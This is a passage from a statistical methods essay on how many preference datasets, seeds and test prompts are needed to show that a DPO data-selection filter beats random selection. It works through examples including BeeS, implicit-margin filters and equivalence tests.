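With many datasets, the multiplier $t$ is close to 1.96. With three it is 4.3, and with two it is 12.7, because a single difference between two numbers gives a very poor estimate of the spread.

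The implicit-margin filter gained 8.0 points on HH and 6.95 on UltraFeedback. The average gain is 7.5 points with a standard error of 0.525, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 14.1. Because the interval excludes zero, a paper could report a significant average gain over two datasets ($p = 0.045$). But on TL;DR the filter lowered the result by 15.75 points, which is far outside the interval. With all three datasets, the average falls to −0.3 and the interval runs from about −34 to 33.

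The interval from two datasets was narrow only because the two gains happened to be similar, which is mainly what a t interval tests when there are only two datasets. If both gains are positive, the interval excludes zero only when the larger is less than about 1.17 times the smaller. Here the ratio is 1.15. The external-margin filter's gains on TL;DR and UltraFeedback, 19.8 and 8.3 points, are both larger than these, but their interval runs from −59 to 87.

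Even with four datasets, the spread between results can understate the uncertainty. The filter of Qi and colleagues beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate on its four datasets, and a t interval for the average gain runs from 0.8 to 1.5 points. But by the earlier rule of thumb, the choice of prompts alone gives each gain a standard error of about 1.4 points, several times the spread between the four. Because all four tests use the same 805 prompts, an error they share moves all the gains together without adding to the spread, which makes the t interval too narrow.

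### Between-dataset variation and the next dataset

Between-dataset variation is how much a filter's true gain differs from one preference dataset to another. The observed gains vary more than the true ones because each also contains measurement error. To estimate the variation in true gains, researchers subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance:

$$\tau^2 \approx s^2 - \overline{\text{SE}^2} .$$

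For the implicit-margin filter, $s$ is 13.4 points over the three datasets. Removing the error from the choice of test prompts, typically 2.6 points, leaves $\tau \approx 13.2$. If training noise were as large as in the Greek-language runs, $\tau$ would still be 11.6. However, these estimates are imprecise because they come from only three datasets. The 95% interval for $s$ runs from 7 to 84 points, and the upper limit is close to the largest difference that win rates allow.

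This variation affects an average over datasets and a prediction for one new dataset differently. As researchers test more datasets, they learn the average more precisely, but the datasets themselves remain just as different. The 95% prediction interval for the gain on the next dataset is

$$\bar{g} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}} .$$

The 1 under the square root represents the new dataset's own departure from the average. Suppose that a filter's observed gains have an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 3:

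| Datasets tested | 95% interval for the average gain | 95% interval for the gain on the next dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −22.0 to 32.0 | −41.7 to 51.7 |
| 3 | −2.5 to 12.5 | −9.9 to 19.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 to 8.1 | −3.3 to 13.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 to 7.1 | −2.1 to 12.1 |
| 100 | 4.4 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 11.0 |

Results from six datasets make it clear that the filter helps on average. But even with results from 100, a developer with new data cannot rule out a loss, because the filter would hurt performance on about one dataset in 20. The average might matter most to someone who maintains a general training library, but the prediction interval is more useful to a developer who will train once, on one dataset.

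For the implicit-margin filter, the prediction interval from HH and UltraFeedback alone runs from −4 to 19 points. It allows for a loss of up to 4 points on the next dataset, but the loss on TL;DR was larger than that. Both kinds of interval assume that the datasets are a random sample from a population in which gains follow a normal distribution, and two gains are too few to test that assumption.

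### Older versions of the argument

Psychologists met this problem long before language model researchers did. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster on average. A test across people may show that another 50 people would probably do the same with these words, but not that they would do so with 20 other nouns and 20 other verbs. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark argued that many studies of language made this mistake by treating a sample of words as if it were all the words of interest.

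Clark's remedy combines two tests. $F_1$ compares the size of the effect with its variation across people, and $F_2$ compares it with the variation across words. The combined statistic is

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2} .$$

If $F_1$ is 20 and $F_2$ is 3, then $\min F'$ is 2.6. $\min F'$ cannot exceed $F_2$ however large $F_1$ becomes, so adding more people cannot make up for having too few words. In a filter experiment, the test prompts correspond to the people, and the preference datasets correspond to the words.

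In a 1976 reply, Wike and Church objected that psychologists rarely choose words at random, so a calculation that assumes random sampling has no firm basis. Researchers don't choose preference datasets at random either. They tend to use popular public ones, which is why UltraFeedback appears in so many papers on filters. The objection weakens the general claim, because without random sampling even a correct interval covers only datasets like those tested. Any wider conclusion needs a separate argument that other datasets are similar in the ways that matter.

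In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), Janez Demšar treats each dataset as one observation when testing a claim across datasets. Repeated runs make that observation more reliable but do not add to the sample size. He prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the t-test because gains on different datasets may not be comparable in size, and one extreme value can dominate an average. The gains in Deng and colleagues' table may not be comparable either. Random pairs scored 84% on HH and 83% on UltraFeedback, so no filter could gain more than about 17 points there, but they scored only 46.5% on TL;DR, which leaves room for a gain of more than 50.

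The Wilcoxon test ranks the changes by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses. For the implicit-margin filter, the gains of 7.0 and 8.0 have ranks 1 and 2, and the loss of 15.8 has rank 3. The ranks of the two gains add up to 3, the same as the rank of the loss, so the test gives no evidence in either direction. Like the sign test, it needs at least six datasets to reach significance.

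In their 2017 paper *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues asked the narrower question of how many of the tested datasets show a real improvement. Counting the significant results can give too high a number, as it can whenever several comparisons are made. One version of their method for estimating the number gives the same count as Holm's correction.

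For the implicit-margin filter, one-sided p-values based on the test prompts are about 0.00002 for UltraFeedback, 0.0002 for HH and nearly 1 for TL;DR. After the correction, the count is two datasets for this filter, two for the external-margin filter and three for BeeS. These counts treat the trained models as fixed, so retraining could change them, and they describe only the datasets tested. The BeeS count means that the BeeS models really beat the random-subset models on all three datasets, but it gives no probability that BeeS would help on a fourth.

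Tal Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) extends Clark's argument to every part of an experiment that researchers could have chosen differently. One of his examples is verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it later. Dozens of laboratories repeated a study of the effect, but they all showed participants the same video of a robbery. They measured the effect precisely for that video, but if it varies between videos, its average over other videos remains very uncertain. Yarkoni points out that a statistical model without a term for videos effectively assumes that this variation is zero. A paper that reports one interval for UltraFeedback and then claims that its filter works on preference data makes the same assumption about datasets.

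### How preference datasets differ

That assumption would be more plausible if preference datasets were all much alike. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public ones in *When Data Is the Algorithm* and found large differences. They used a language model to sort the prompts into task categories and a reward model to score both responses in each pair.

The datasets also get their labels in different ways. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and people rated those in HelpSteer. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the rejected response is a program with bugs that the dataset's creator inserted deliberately. TuluDPO and ORPO combine data from several sources.

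The reward model agreed with the label on 70% to 80% of pairs in every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, where agreement was higher. In HelpSteer, most pairs had two responses with similar reward scores, while the other general datasets had more pairs with a large difference. A filter that selects the 10% of pairs with the largest external margins would therefore keep many clear pairs in some datasets and fewer in others.

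Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen on each dataset. Unlike the three columns from Deng and colleagues, their comparison uses the same 14 benchmarks throughout. The datasets had very different effects. Training Llama on Code-Preference-Pairs raised its score on the coding test HumanEval from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered it on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 55.0% to 45.1%.

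They then applied one filter to all five datasets, keeping only pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher. The last two columns show how much this raised each model's average over the 14 benchmarks, compared with training on the unfiltered dataset:

| Dataset | Pairs | Information-seeking prompts | Mathematics | Coding | Gain, Llama | Gain, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
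| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 38% | 17% | 12% | +0.98 | +0.92 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 38% | 29% | 9% | +0.87 | +0.57 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 49% | 4% | 13% | +1.46 | +0.65 |
| HelpSteer | 11,000 | 51% | 3% | 5% | +0.92 | +1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | +0.46 | +0.71 |

All ten gains are positive, and they vary little. The 95% interval for the average gain across datasets is 0.5 to 1.4 points for Llama and 0.4 to 1.4 for Qwen. The prediction interval for the gain on another dataset is −0.1 to 2.0 for Llama and −0.3 to 2.1 for Qwen. Djuhera and colleagues also tried the filter on a sixth dataset, HelpSteer3, where the gain was 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen.

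This is much better evidence of a general effect than two datasets could give, and it shows that the effect does not have to vary widely between datasets. Removing only the pairs that are wrongly ordered according to a reward model may be safer than keeping only the most extreme 2% to 10%. However, the baseline is the full dataset, so the gains might partly come from shorter training. Djuhera and colleagues also report no random subsets or repeated runs. With a single score for each combination, training noise could account for much of the variation. Datasets with high gains for Llama did not tend to have high gains for Qwen (correlation −0.05).

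Results on HelpSteer3 also show that one filter can help on a dataset where another does not. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, the average score fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Deng and colleagues had found that selecting pairs with large external margins beat random selection on UltraFeedback and TL;DR. A developer who had read only those earlier results might well have expected a gain on HelpSteer3. The two studies also used different reward models, keep rates, baselines and tests, so the drop is not a failed replication.

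### Variants of UltraFeedback and extra models

The number of datasets matters only if they are reasonably independent. The main BeeS results use UltraFeedback and two variants, Llama-UltraFeedback and Mistral-UltraFeedback. Each variant uses the same prompts, with five new responses per prompt sampled from a Llama or Mistral model. A small reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected ones. The variants therefore test whether BeeS works with different responses and labels, but not whether it works on different kinds of prompts.

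If the gains on $n$ related datasets have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent datasets. Four variants with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 datasets. No one has published an estimate of $\rho$ for filters on the UltraFeedback family, but since the prompts are the same, it could easily be high.

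Overlap is harder to notice when datasets have different names. TuluDPO contains many of the UltraFeedback prompts, and Djuhera and colleagues removed the duplicates before combining the two. They say that the two datasets' responses to the same prompt usually differ only slightly, mostly in style. Their six datasets also include two generations of HelpSteer. If the six datasets were independent, the filter's win on all six would give $p = 0.031$ in a sign test, but this much overlap makes the evidence weaker. Gao and colleagues used UltraFeedback and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, which is a mixture, so its sources also need to be checked for overlap with UltraFeedback.

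Testing more models does not make up for having too few datasets. Suppose a filter's true gain typically varies by 3 points between datasets and 2 points between models. With one dataset and one model, the estimate of the general gain has a standard error of $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.6$ points from these two sources. With 20 models on the same dataset, it is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2/20} \approx 3.0$, and adding more models can never bring it below 3. The seven BeeS comparisons with the full dataset all belong to the UltraFeedback family, so their average gain supports a claim about many models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, but not about other datasets.

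Testing extra models can show whether results vary between models. In experiments with 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, Zhang and colleagues found that a pair can help one model and harm another. Their analysis uses only one dataset, so it cannot show whether results also vary between datasets.

### What two datasets can show

An experiment on two datasets is still useful. If a filter beats random subsets over several runs on HH, it works on HH with that model and judge. A developer whose data closely resembles HH has good reason to try it. A similar result on a second dataset shows that the effect is not peculiar to the first.

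A single dataset can also refute a universal claim. If selecting pairs with large implicit margins still does worse than random selection on TL;DR when researchers retrain the models, then it does not always beat random selection, however many other datasets show a gain. The same table counts against the claim that more preference data is always better, because the full TL;DR dataset did worse than 2,000 random pairs from it.

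Two datasets are more informative if researchers already know how much gains vary between datasets. If earlier work had established that gains from similar filters vary by about 3 points, the interval for the implicit-margin filter's average gain on HH and UltraFeedback would be $7.5 \pm 1.96 \times 3/\sqrt{2}$, or 3.3 to 11.6 points. This calculation is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the assumed 3 points. The loss on TL;DR is almost eight times that distance from the average, so the assumption would have been badly wrong for this filter. Using the small spread from the filter of Djuhera and colleagues would have been even worse.

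The best reply is that scientists often generalise from a mechanism instead of a large sample. Engineers do not need to test a bridge design on hundreds of rivers if they understand the forces on it. Deng and colleagues propose that BeeS works by avoiding wrong labels, and two datasets could be enough to test that explanation. Researchers could reverse a random 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in each dataset. If the explanation is right, the filter's lead over random selection should grow each time. If the lead grew in two very different datasets, there would be good reason to expect gains wherever labels are noisy and the margins can detect the errors. A developer could then check those two conditions on new data before using the filter.

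Researchers have to make the prediction before they see the results, because any two datasets differ in many ways and they can nearly always find an explanation afterwards. Deng and colleagues attribute the external-margin filter's poor result on HH to the use of a reward model on unfamiliar kinds of preference. This is plausible, and they could test it by measuring how often the reward model's preferences match people's on HH. But with a poor result on only one of three datasets, many other explanations would fit equally well.

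Gao and colleagues make the broader claim that difficult pairs harm a model because they exceed its capacity. Their direct evidence is an experiment with three model sizes, which used only Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. They also found that difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback than in the Argilla dataset, and they link this to mislabeled pairs in UltraFeedback. That may be correct, but mislabeling is a different mechanism from limited capacity. The two datasets also differ in size by a factor of nearly nine, so comparing them cannot distinguish these explanations.

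### The same limit on null results

A filter that fails on two datasets may still help on others. If its measured gains were −1 and +1 points, the average would be zero, but the 95% t interval would run from −12.7 to 12.7 points. The result would be compatible with a large average benefit or a large average harm.

This limit applies to Oh and colleagues, who found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO. Their three settings come from only two datasets, because harmlessness and helpfulness are both parts of HH. They acknowledge that their finding may not extend to areas like code generation and long-form reasoning, but they conclude that active selection has little to offer for modern language models in general.

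Their own results vary considerably between settings. The table shows how far active selection was ahead of random selection in win rate, averaged over the same three models:

| Judge | Harmlessness (HH) | Helpfulness (HH) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +13.4 | −5.7 | −21.1 |
| Skywork | −1.6 | −6.7 | +9.8 |

With the Skywork judge, a test on HH alone would have favoured random selection, while a test on UltraFeedback alone would have favoured active selection. With DeBERTa, even the two parts of HH gave opposite results. The largest averages come from settings in which some runs collapsed, so they are poor estimates of a typical difference, but they don't rule out datasets on which active selection would help.

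The results refute the claim that active selection reliably beats random selection, since it performed clearly worse in several settings with stable training. To conclude that active selection has no useful benefit in general, researchers would need enough independent datasets for the interval around the average gain to exclude any benefit worth having. Even then, it could still help on some datasets.

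## Designing an experiment that supports the claim

Suppose a research group has enough compute for 20 training runs to test a filter, ten on filtered pairs and ten on random subsets of the same size. It could do all 20 runs on one dataset, or do one run of each kind on each of ten datasets. The better choice depends on which source of error is largest.

### The variance of the average gain

The group uses $D$ preference datasets and trains each arm with $S$ seeds on every one. For each dataset, it subtracts the average baseline score from the average filtered score. It then averages the $D$ gains. The variance of that average is

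$$\text{Var}(\bar{g}) = \frac{T}{D} + \frac{2R}{DS} + \frac{P}{D},$$

and its square root is the standard error. $T$ is the between-dataset variance, or $\tau^2$ in the notation of the previous section. $R$ is the variance between runs of one recipe on one dataset, scored on the same prompts each time. $P$ is the variance that the choice of test prompts adds to a paired comparison on one dataset.

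The difference between two arms has a variance of $2R/S$, as in the earlier formula for the number of runs. Adding $T$ and $P$ gives the variance of one dataset's gain, and averaging $D$ independent gains divides that variance by $D$.

The formula assumes that the datasets are independent random draws from the population named in the claim, that $T$, $R$ and $P$ are the same for all of them, and that the base model and judge are fixed. It also assumes that the two arms' runs are independent, which is reasonable for filters because the arms train on different pairs. But in a simulation like the one in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), researchers can replay the same random events under two policies, and a positive correlation between the outcomes would shrink the run term.

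Finally, each dataset needs its own test prompts. If every model answers one shared set, prompts that happen to favor filtering raise the measured gain on every dataset. In the worst case, the last term is then $P$ instead of $P/D$, and adding datasets does not reduce it.

The formula needs $P$ only if the claim extends beyond the tested prompts. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that repeated runs on a shared test set measure the difference between two methods on that set only. If one method happens to suit those items, more runs will not reduce the resulting error in a broader claim, and the spread between runs will not reveal it. For one sentiment test with 872 examples, they calculate that wrongly adding the variance $P$ would raise the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20.

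### Dividing 20 training runs

Suppose $T = 25$, $R = 4$ and $P = 2$, in squared percentage points. True gains then typically vary by 5 points between datasets, and scores by 2 points between runs. The earlier rule of thumb gives a $P$ of about 2 for 805 prompts at a win rate near 20%. This value is slightly too high because it includes chance variation in the sampled answers, which $R$ also covers.

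With two arms and 20 runs, $D \times S = 10$, so the run term is always 0.8. Only the other two terms depend on how the group divides the runs. The table gives the standard error in points:

| Datasets × seeds per arm | $T = 25$, separate prompts | $T = 25$, shared prompts | $T = 0$, separate prompts | $T = 0$, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 × 5 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
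| 5 × 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 × 1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With $T = 25$ and separate prompts, going from two datasets to ten halves the standard error without any extra training. The confidence interval shrinks even more, because the group has to estimate the spread from the same few gains. A typical 95% interval would extend 48 points either side of the average with two datasets, 6.9 with five and 4.2 with ten.

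If $T$ is zero, adding datasets helps only by adding test prompts, so it does not help when the datasets share a test set. One dataset with ten seeds and 8,050 prompts would also give a standard error of 1.0.

Published results give a wide range for these variances. For the implicit-margin filter of Deng and colleagues, the earlier estimate from three datasets corresponds to a $T$ of about 170. For the filter of Djuhera and colleagues, which removes only the pairs that a reward model ranks in the wrong order, $T$ was well below 1, though the benchmark scores were on a different scale.

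Estimates of $R$ differ too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO under five seeds. The model's scores on school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so $R$ was about 5. In the same study, ORPO, another preference-training method, had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. For reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that confirming a 2-point gain takes about 100 seeds per arm, which implies an $R$ of about 25.

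### When a second seed is worth its cost

If every training run takes the same resources and adding a dataset takes no extra resources, training with one seed on each of as many datasets as possible gives the most precise average. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the equivalent result for tests of coding agents on rewritten versions of the same software. For a fixed number of runs, the variance is lowest when each run uses a new version.

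But a new dataset may need cleaning, test prompts and a freshly trained selector. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) includes such costs in a similar calculation for automated research, where each idea has several implementations and each implementation several seeds. Applied to filters, its result is that a second seed lowers the variance for the same total cost only if

$$\frac{\text{cost of preparing a dataset}}{\text{cost of one filtered run and one baseline run}} > \frac{T + P}{R}.$$

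With the illustrative values, the right-hand side is 6.75. Selective DPO trains six scoring models on half a dataset each, which takes as much compute as three pairs of runs at a 50% keep rate. Three is below the 6.75 threshold, so a new dataset would still be the better use of the budget. If $T$ were zero, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and a second seed would be better.

### What one seed per dataset cannot show

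With one seed per arm, the group has only one gain per dataset. The variance of those gains estimates the sum $T + 2R + P$, which is 35 in the example. A filter with $T = 1$ and $R = 16$ would give the same sum, so the group could not distinguish the two cases from ten single gains alone.

The confidence interval for the average gain is still valid, because its width depends only on the sum. But a developer with new data needs to know $T$. If the average gain is 5 points and $T = 25$, the filter lowers the win rate on about 16% of datasets. If $T = 1$, it almost never does, and the apparent failures come from unlucky training runs, which a developer could repeat.

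A few repeated runs are enough to start separating the two. The group could use eight datasets, with two seeds per arm on two of them and one seed per arm on the other six. This design also takes 20 runs, and the standard error rises only from 1.9 to 2.1 points. Runs that share a dataset and an arm differ only through randomness in training, so their spread estimates $R$. Subtracting $2R$ and $P$ from the variance of the single-seed gains then estimates $T$. The estimate of $R$ will be rough because two repeated datasets give only four independent comparisons.

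### The mixed-effects model

A linear mixed-effects model estimates these variances together. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend such models for comparing trained systems. They contain fixed effects, which are unknown constants, and random effects, which vary from one sampled unit to the next. For a filter experiment, the score on one test prompt can be written as

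$$y_{dask} = \alpha + u_d + (\mu + v_d)F_a + q_{dk} + w_{dk}F_a + r_{das} + e_{dask}.$$

The subscripts $d$, $a$, $s$ and $k$ identify the dataset, arm, seed and prompt. $F_a$ is 1 for the filter and 0 for the baseline. A score is the sum of the average baseline score, adjustments for the dataset and prompt, the effect of the filter if the model was trained on filtered data, and random variation.

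| Term | What it estimates | Role in the variance formula |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | average baseline score | none |
| $\mu$ | average gain over all datasets | the quantity of interest |
| $u_d$ | how high scores are on dataset $d$ in both arms | cancels out of the gain |
| $v_d$ | how far the gain on dataset $d$ differs from $\mu$ | its variance is $T$ |
| $q_{dk}$ | how easy prompt $k$ is for both arms | cancels out of the gain |
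| $w_{dk}$ | how much more the filter helps on prompt $k$ than on others | its variance, divided by the number of prompts, is $P$ |
| $r_{das}$ | luck in one training run | the main part of $R$ |
| $e_{dask}$ | luck in one sampled answer and verdict | its variance, divided by the number of prompts, is the rest of $R$ |

Adding prompts reduces the contribution of $e$ but not that of $r$. Wang points out that sampling noise is independent from one question to the next, whereas a training seed can shift the scores on many questions together.

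Leaving out $v_d$ is the most damaging mistake. With two datasets and five seeds, the illustrative values would then typically give a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 3.8. Treating datasets as fixed has the same effect, but is legitimate if the claim is only about those datasets. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners' responses, similarly points out that consistent results from repeated runs of one prompt on one model generalise only to that prompt and model.

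To test whether the filter works on average, Hagmann and colleagues would fit the model with $\mu$ fixed at zero and again with $\mu$ free, then compare how well the two versions fit the data. This comparison is unreliable with few datasets, partly because the software can estimate $T$ as exactly zero by chance. When every dataset has the same number of runs, a t-test on the $D$ dataset gains is simpler and more reliable.

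The model can also include a property of the data, such as the share of mislabelled pairs. If gains rise with that share, adding a term for the share multiplied by $F_a$ would explain part of $T$. A developer could then measure the label errors in a new dataset and predict the gain from filtering it more accurately than by using the overall average.

A very small p-value does not show that an effect is large or that it holds on other datasets. When Hagmann and colleagues retrained a published summarisation method, it beat its baseline on one set of news articles by 0.57 points on a word-overlap score, with a p-value below 0.0001. The effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the test covered only that dataset.

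### Claiming that a filter is no better than random

A non-significant gain does not show that a filter is useless. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) compared targeted with random synthetic training images, using eight seeds per arm and a rule fixed in advance. The gap was about a third of the size the rule required. The paper concludes only that there is no effect larger than the required size, but this is still slightly too strong, because the true effect could exceed that size even though the measured gap did not.

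In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. Unlike in the usual test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $\delta$ in one direction or the other, and researchers must reject both possibilities. Testing each at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The claim that a filter is no better than random selection concerns only one direction, so only the upper end of that interval must lie below $\delta$.

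Suppose five runs per arm on one dataset give a gain of 0.3 points, with $R = 4$. For a claim about those test prompts, the 90% interval runs from about −2.1 to 2.7. With a margin of 2 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes gains larger than the margin. If $R$ were 1, the interval would run from −0.9 to 1.5, and the researchers could say that the filter has no useful benefit on that dataset.

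When nobody has set a margin in advance, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. In the example with $R = 4$, that is ±2.7 points. Readers can then judge whether a benefit of that size would matter to them.

Knopov and Shvai show how often small experiments fail this test. An earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model used two runs per method. The measured difference was smaller than the equivalence margin, but the 90% interval was almost four times as wide as the range the margin allowed. Even if the methods had been identical, the experiment would have had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs per method.

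For an experiment to have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of $\delta$ when the true gain is zero, the standard error of the estimated gain must be at most $\delta/(1.645 + 0.84)$, or about $\delta/2.5$. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 60 runs per arm to have that chance of ruling out a 2-point benefit from selecting reasoning examples.

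A claim that filtering has no benefit in general needs many datasets instead. With one seed per arm and the illustrative variances, ruling out an average benefit of 2 points would take about 54 datasets, or 17 if $T$ were 1. Even if the average benefit were zero, the true gain would exceed 2 points on about a third of datasets if $T = 25$.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses the right unit of analysis, which is the model rather than the seed. To test whether two probing methods were equivalent across ten language models, it averaged the results across seeds for each model and ran the test on the ten averages. A filter study can likewise average the runs on each dataset and run its test on those averages. It should also check for collapsed runs before averaging. Knopov and Shvai warn that five runs per arm will often include no rare failures, which can make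 two methods look equivalent when one fails more often.

### Minimum evidence for each claim

The table gives the evidence needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points at the 5% significance level. It assumes a win rate near 20%, $R = 4$ and $T = 25$. For claims that extend to other base models, it also assumes that the true gain has a variance of 4 between models.

| | This model beats that one | The filter beats random selection on this dataset | The filter helps generally |
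|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 500 | 805, or 2,000 with fewer seeds | 805 separate prompts per dataset |
| Seeds per arm | 1 | 7 with 805 prompts, 4 with 2,000 | 1 per dataset, plus some repeats to estimate $R$ |
| Baselines | the other model | a new random subset for each seed | a random subset of every dataset |
| Datasets | 1 | 1 | 13 for one named base model, 15 for base models generally |
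| Base models | 1 | 1, named in the claim | 1 if named, otherwise a different one for each dataset |
| Training runs | 2 | 14 or 8 | 26 or 30, plus repeats |

These numbers all follow from requiring 80% power, which limits the standard error to 5/2.8, or 1.79 points, and the variance to 3.19.

- For two fixed models, only the prompts matter, and $0.16/n$ reaches that limit at about 500 prompts.
- For one dataset, the variance is $8/S + P$. With 805 prompts $P$ is 2, so $S$ must be 7. With 2,000 prompts $P$ is 0.8, and $S = 4$ is enough. A t-test needs one or two more runs per arm.
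- For the general claim with one seed, the variance is $35/D$, which gives 11 datasets, or 13 after allowing for the t-test. A different base model for each dataset raises 35 to 39 and the requirement to 15 datasets.

If the group trained only one base model, it could not support a claim about base models generally, however many datasets it used, because a between-model variance of 4 exceeds the 3.19 allowed.

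These numbers depend on the values assumed here, so they are not thresholds for other experiments. If $T$ were 1, six datasets would be enough instead of 13. If the true gain were 2 points, comparing the two fixed models would take about 3,100 prompts, and supporting the general claim would take about 70 datasets. Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference when the variance per question is 0.11. With the variance of 0.16 used here, it would take about 1,400.

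The right baseline depends on the claim. Showing that a filter beats training on all the data requires a comparison with training on the full dataset. Showing that the filter's own rule matters requires a comparison with the best simpler filter, which can be much harder. For example, detecting BeeS's average lead of about 1.5 points over filtering by the implicit margin alone would take more than 120 datasets if the variances stayed the same.

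*DISCOVER* (2026) presents a method for selecting image-and-text problems for reinforcement learning and supports it with good evidence from one dataset. The researchers fixed three seeds in advance and reported every run they launched. With 10% of the data, the method beat random selection by 3.25 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.4. With 5%, random selection had scored higher in a single run. The method led by 3 points on average, but the scores varied too much to show which was better. All the runs used the same training dataset, so the interval does not apply to other datasets.

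### An analysis plan for one filter

A group could test BeeS as follows, using Llama-3-8B and 6,000 pairs from each dataset.

1. Write down the claim. Here it is that BeeS gives a higher length-controlled win rate than random selection, on average over English preference datasets. The test should detect a gain of 5 points, the lower end of the lead that Deng and colleagues report over random subsets of UltraFeedback and Llama-UltraFeedback. The group treats an average gain below 3 points as too small to matter.
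2. Run a pilot with five seeds per arm on a dataset that will not count towards the result. If the pilot gives $R = 4$, plan with its upper 80% confidence limit, which is 7. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations of equivalence tests, using the pilot estimate itself gave 60% to 66% power instead of the intended 80%, and using the upper limit raised this to 78% to 80%. With $R = 7$, the requirement rises from 13 datasets to 15.
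3. Tune both arms on the pilot dataset, with the same range of settings and the same rule for choosing among them. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) is a good model for this step. It uses five seeds for tuning, freezes every choice, and then makes the final comparison on five new seeds.
4. Choose the 15 datasets by a written rule, remove overlapping prompts, and set aside 805 test prompts from each. One fixed model writes all the reference answers.
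5. Train each arm once on every dataset and a second time on three of them. Draw a new random subset and train a new BeeS selector for every run. Check that a new seed really changes the training. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 12 of 20 DPO variants ended with exactly the same loss under all five seeds.
6. Score every model with the main judge and again with an unrelated one. Report all runs, including any that collapse.
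7. Compute one gain per dataset and a 95% t interval for the average. If the interval lies above zero, BeeS helps on average. If the upper end of the 90% interval is below 3 points, it has no useful average benefit. If neither holds, the result is inconclusive. Both can hold at once, in which case the benefit is real but too small to matter.
8. Fit the mixed-effects model to estimate $T$, and report a prediction interval for the next dataset. Correct all the secondary comparisons together, including those left out of the paper. The *evalci* library does this automatically for every pair of models it compares.

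The pilot and main experiment take 46 short runs at 3.6 GPU-hours each, or about 166 GPU-hours in total. This is less compute than five full UltraFeedback runs, but it excludes tuning and the selectors. Finding 15 independent datasets may be harder than paying for the compute, because many public collections share sources. With only eight datasets, the same plan would usually detect an average gain of about 7 points but not one of 5.

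The plan also has limited ability to show that filtering has no benefit. If the measured average gain were zero and the variances matched the original ones, the 90% interval would extend about 2.7 points either side, so the group could rule out an average benefit of 3 points but not one of 2.

Qi and colleagues tested their filter on four datasets and describe it as consistently better than other selection methods. Under this plan, they would need more datasets and separate test prompts to extend that claim to other datasets. Their results could still have served as a pilot, since the similar gains suggest that $T$ may be small for their filter.

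### A cheaper version for a small laboratory

A laboratory that has enough compute for only ten short runs should choose one dataset and limit its claim to that dataset. It could train five models on BeeS subsets of HH and five on random subsets, with 6,000 pairs in each subset, then test every model on 2,000 held-out prompts. With $R = 4$ and $P = 0.8$, the standard error is 1.5 points, and a t-test would usually detect a gain of about 5 points. The experiment would take about 36 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model and less with a smaller one.

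The laboratory should still fix the settings, seeds and margin in advance and tune on separate prompts. It can skip the mixed-effects model, because one dataset gives no information about $T$. Its claim should include everything it held fixed: "On HH, with this base model and judge, BeeS beats random selection at 6,000 pairs."

With only two more runs, one per arm on TL;DR, the laboratory could check for a large failure outside HH. The standard error of that single comparison is about 3 points, so a small gain or loss could easily be noise. But a loss as large as the implicit-margin filter's 16 points would stand out, and the laboratory could then warn readers not to assume that the HH result carries over.
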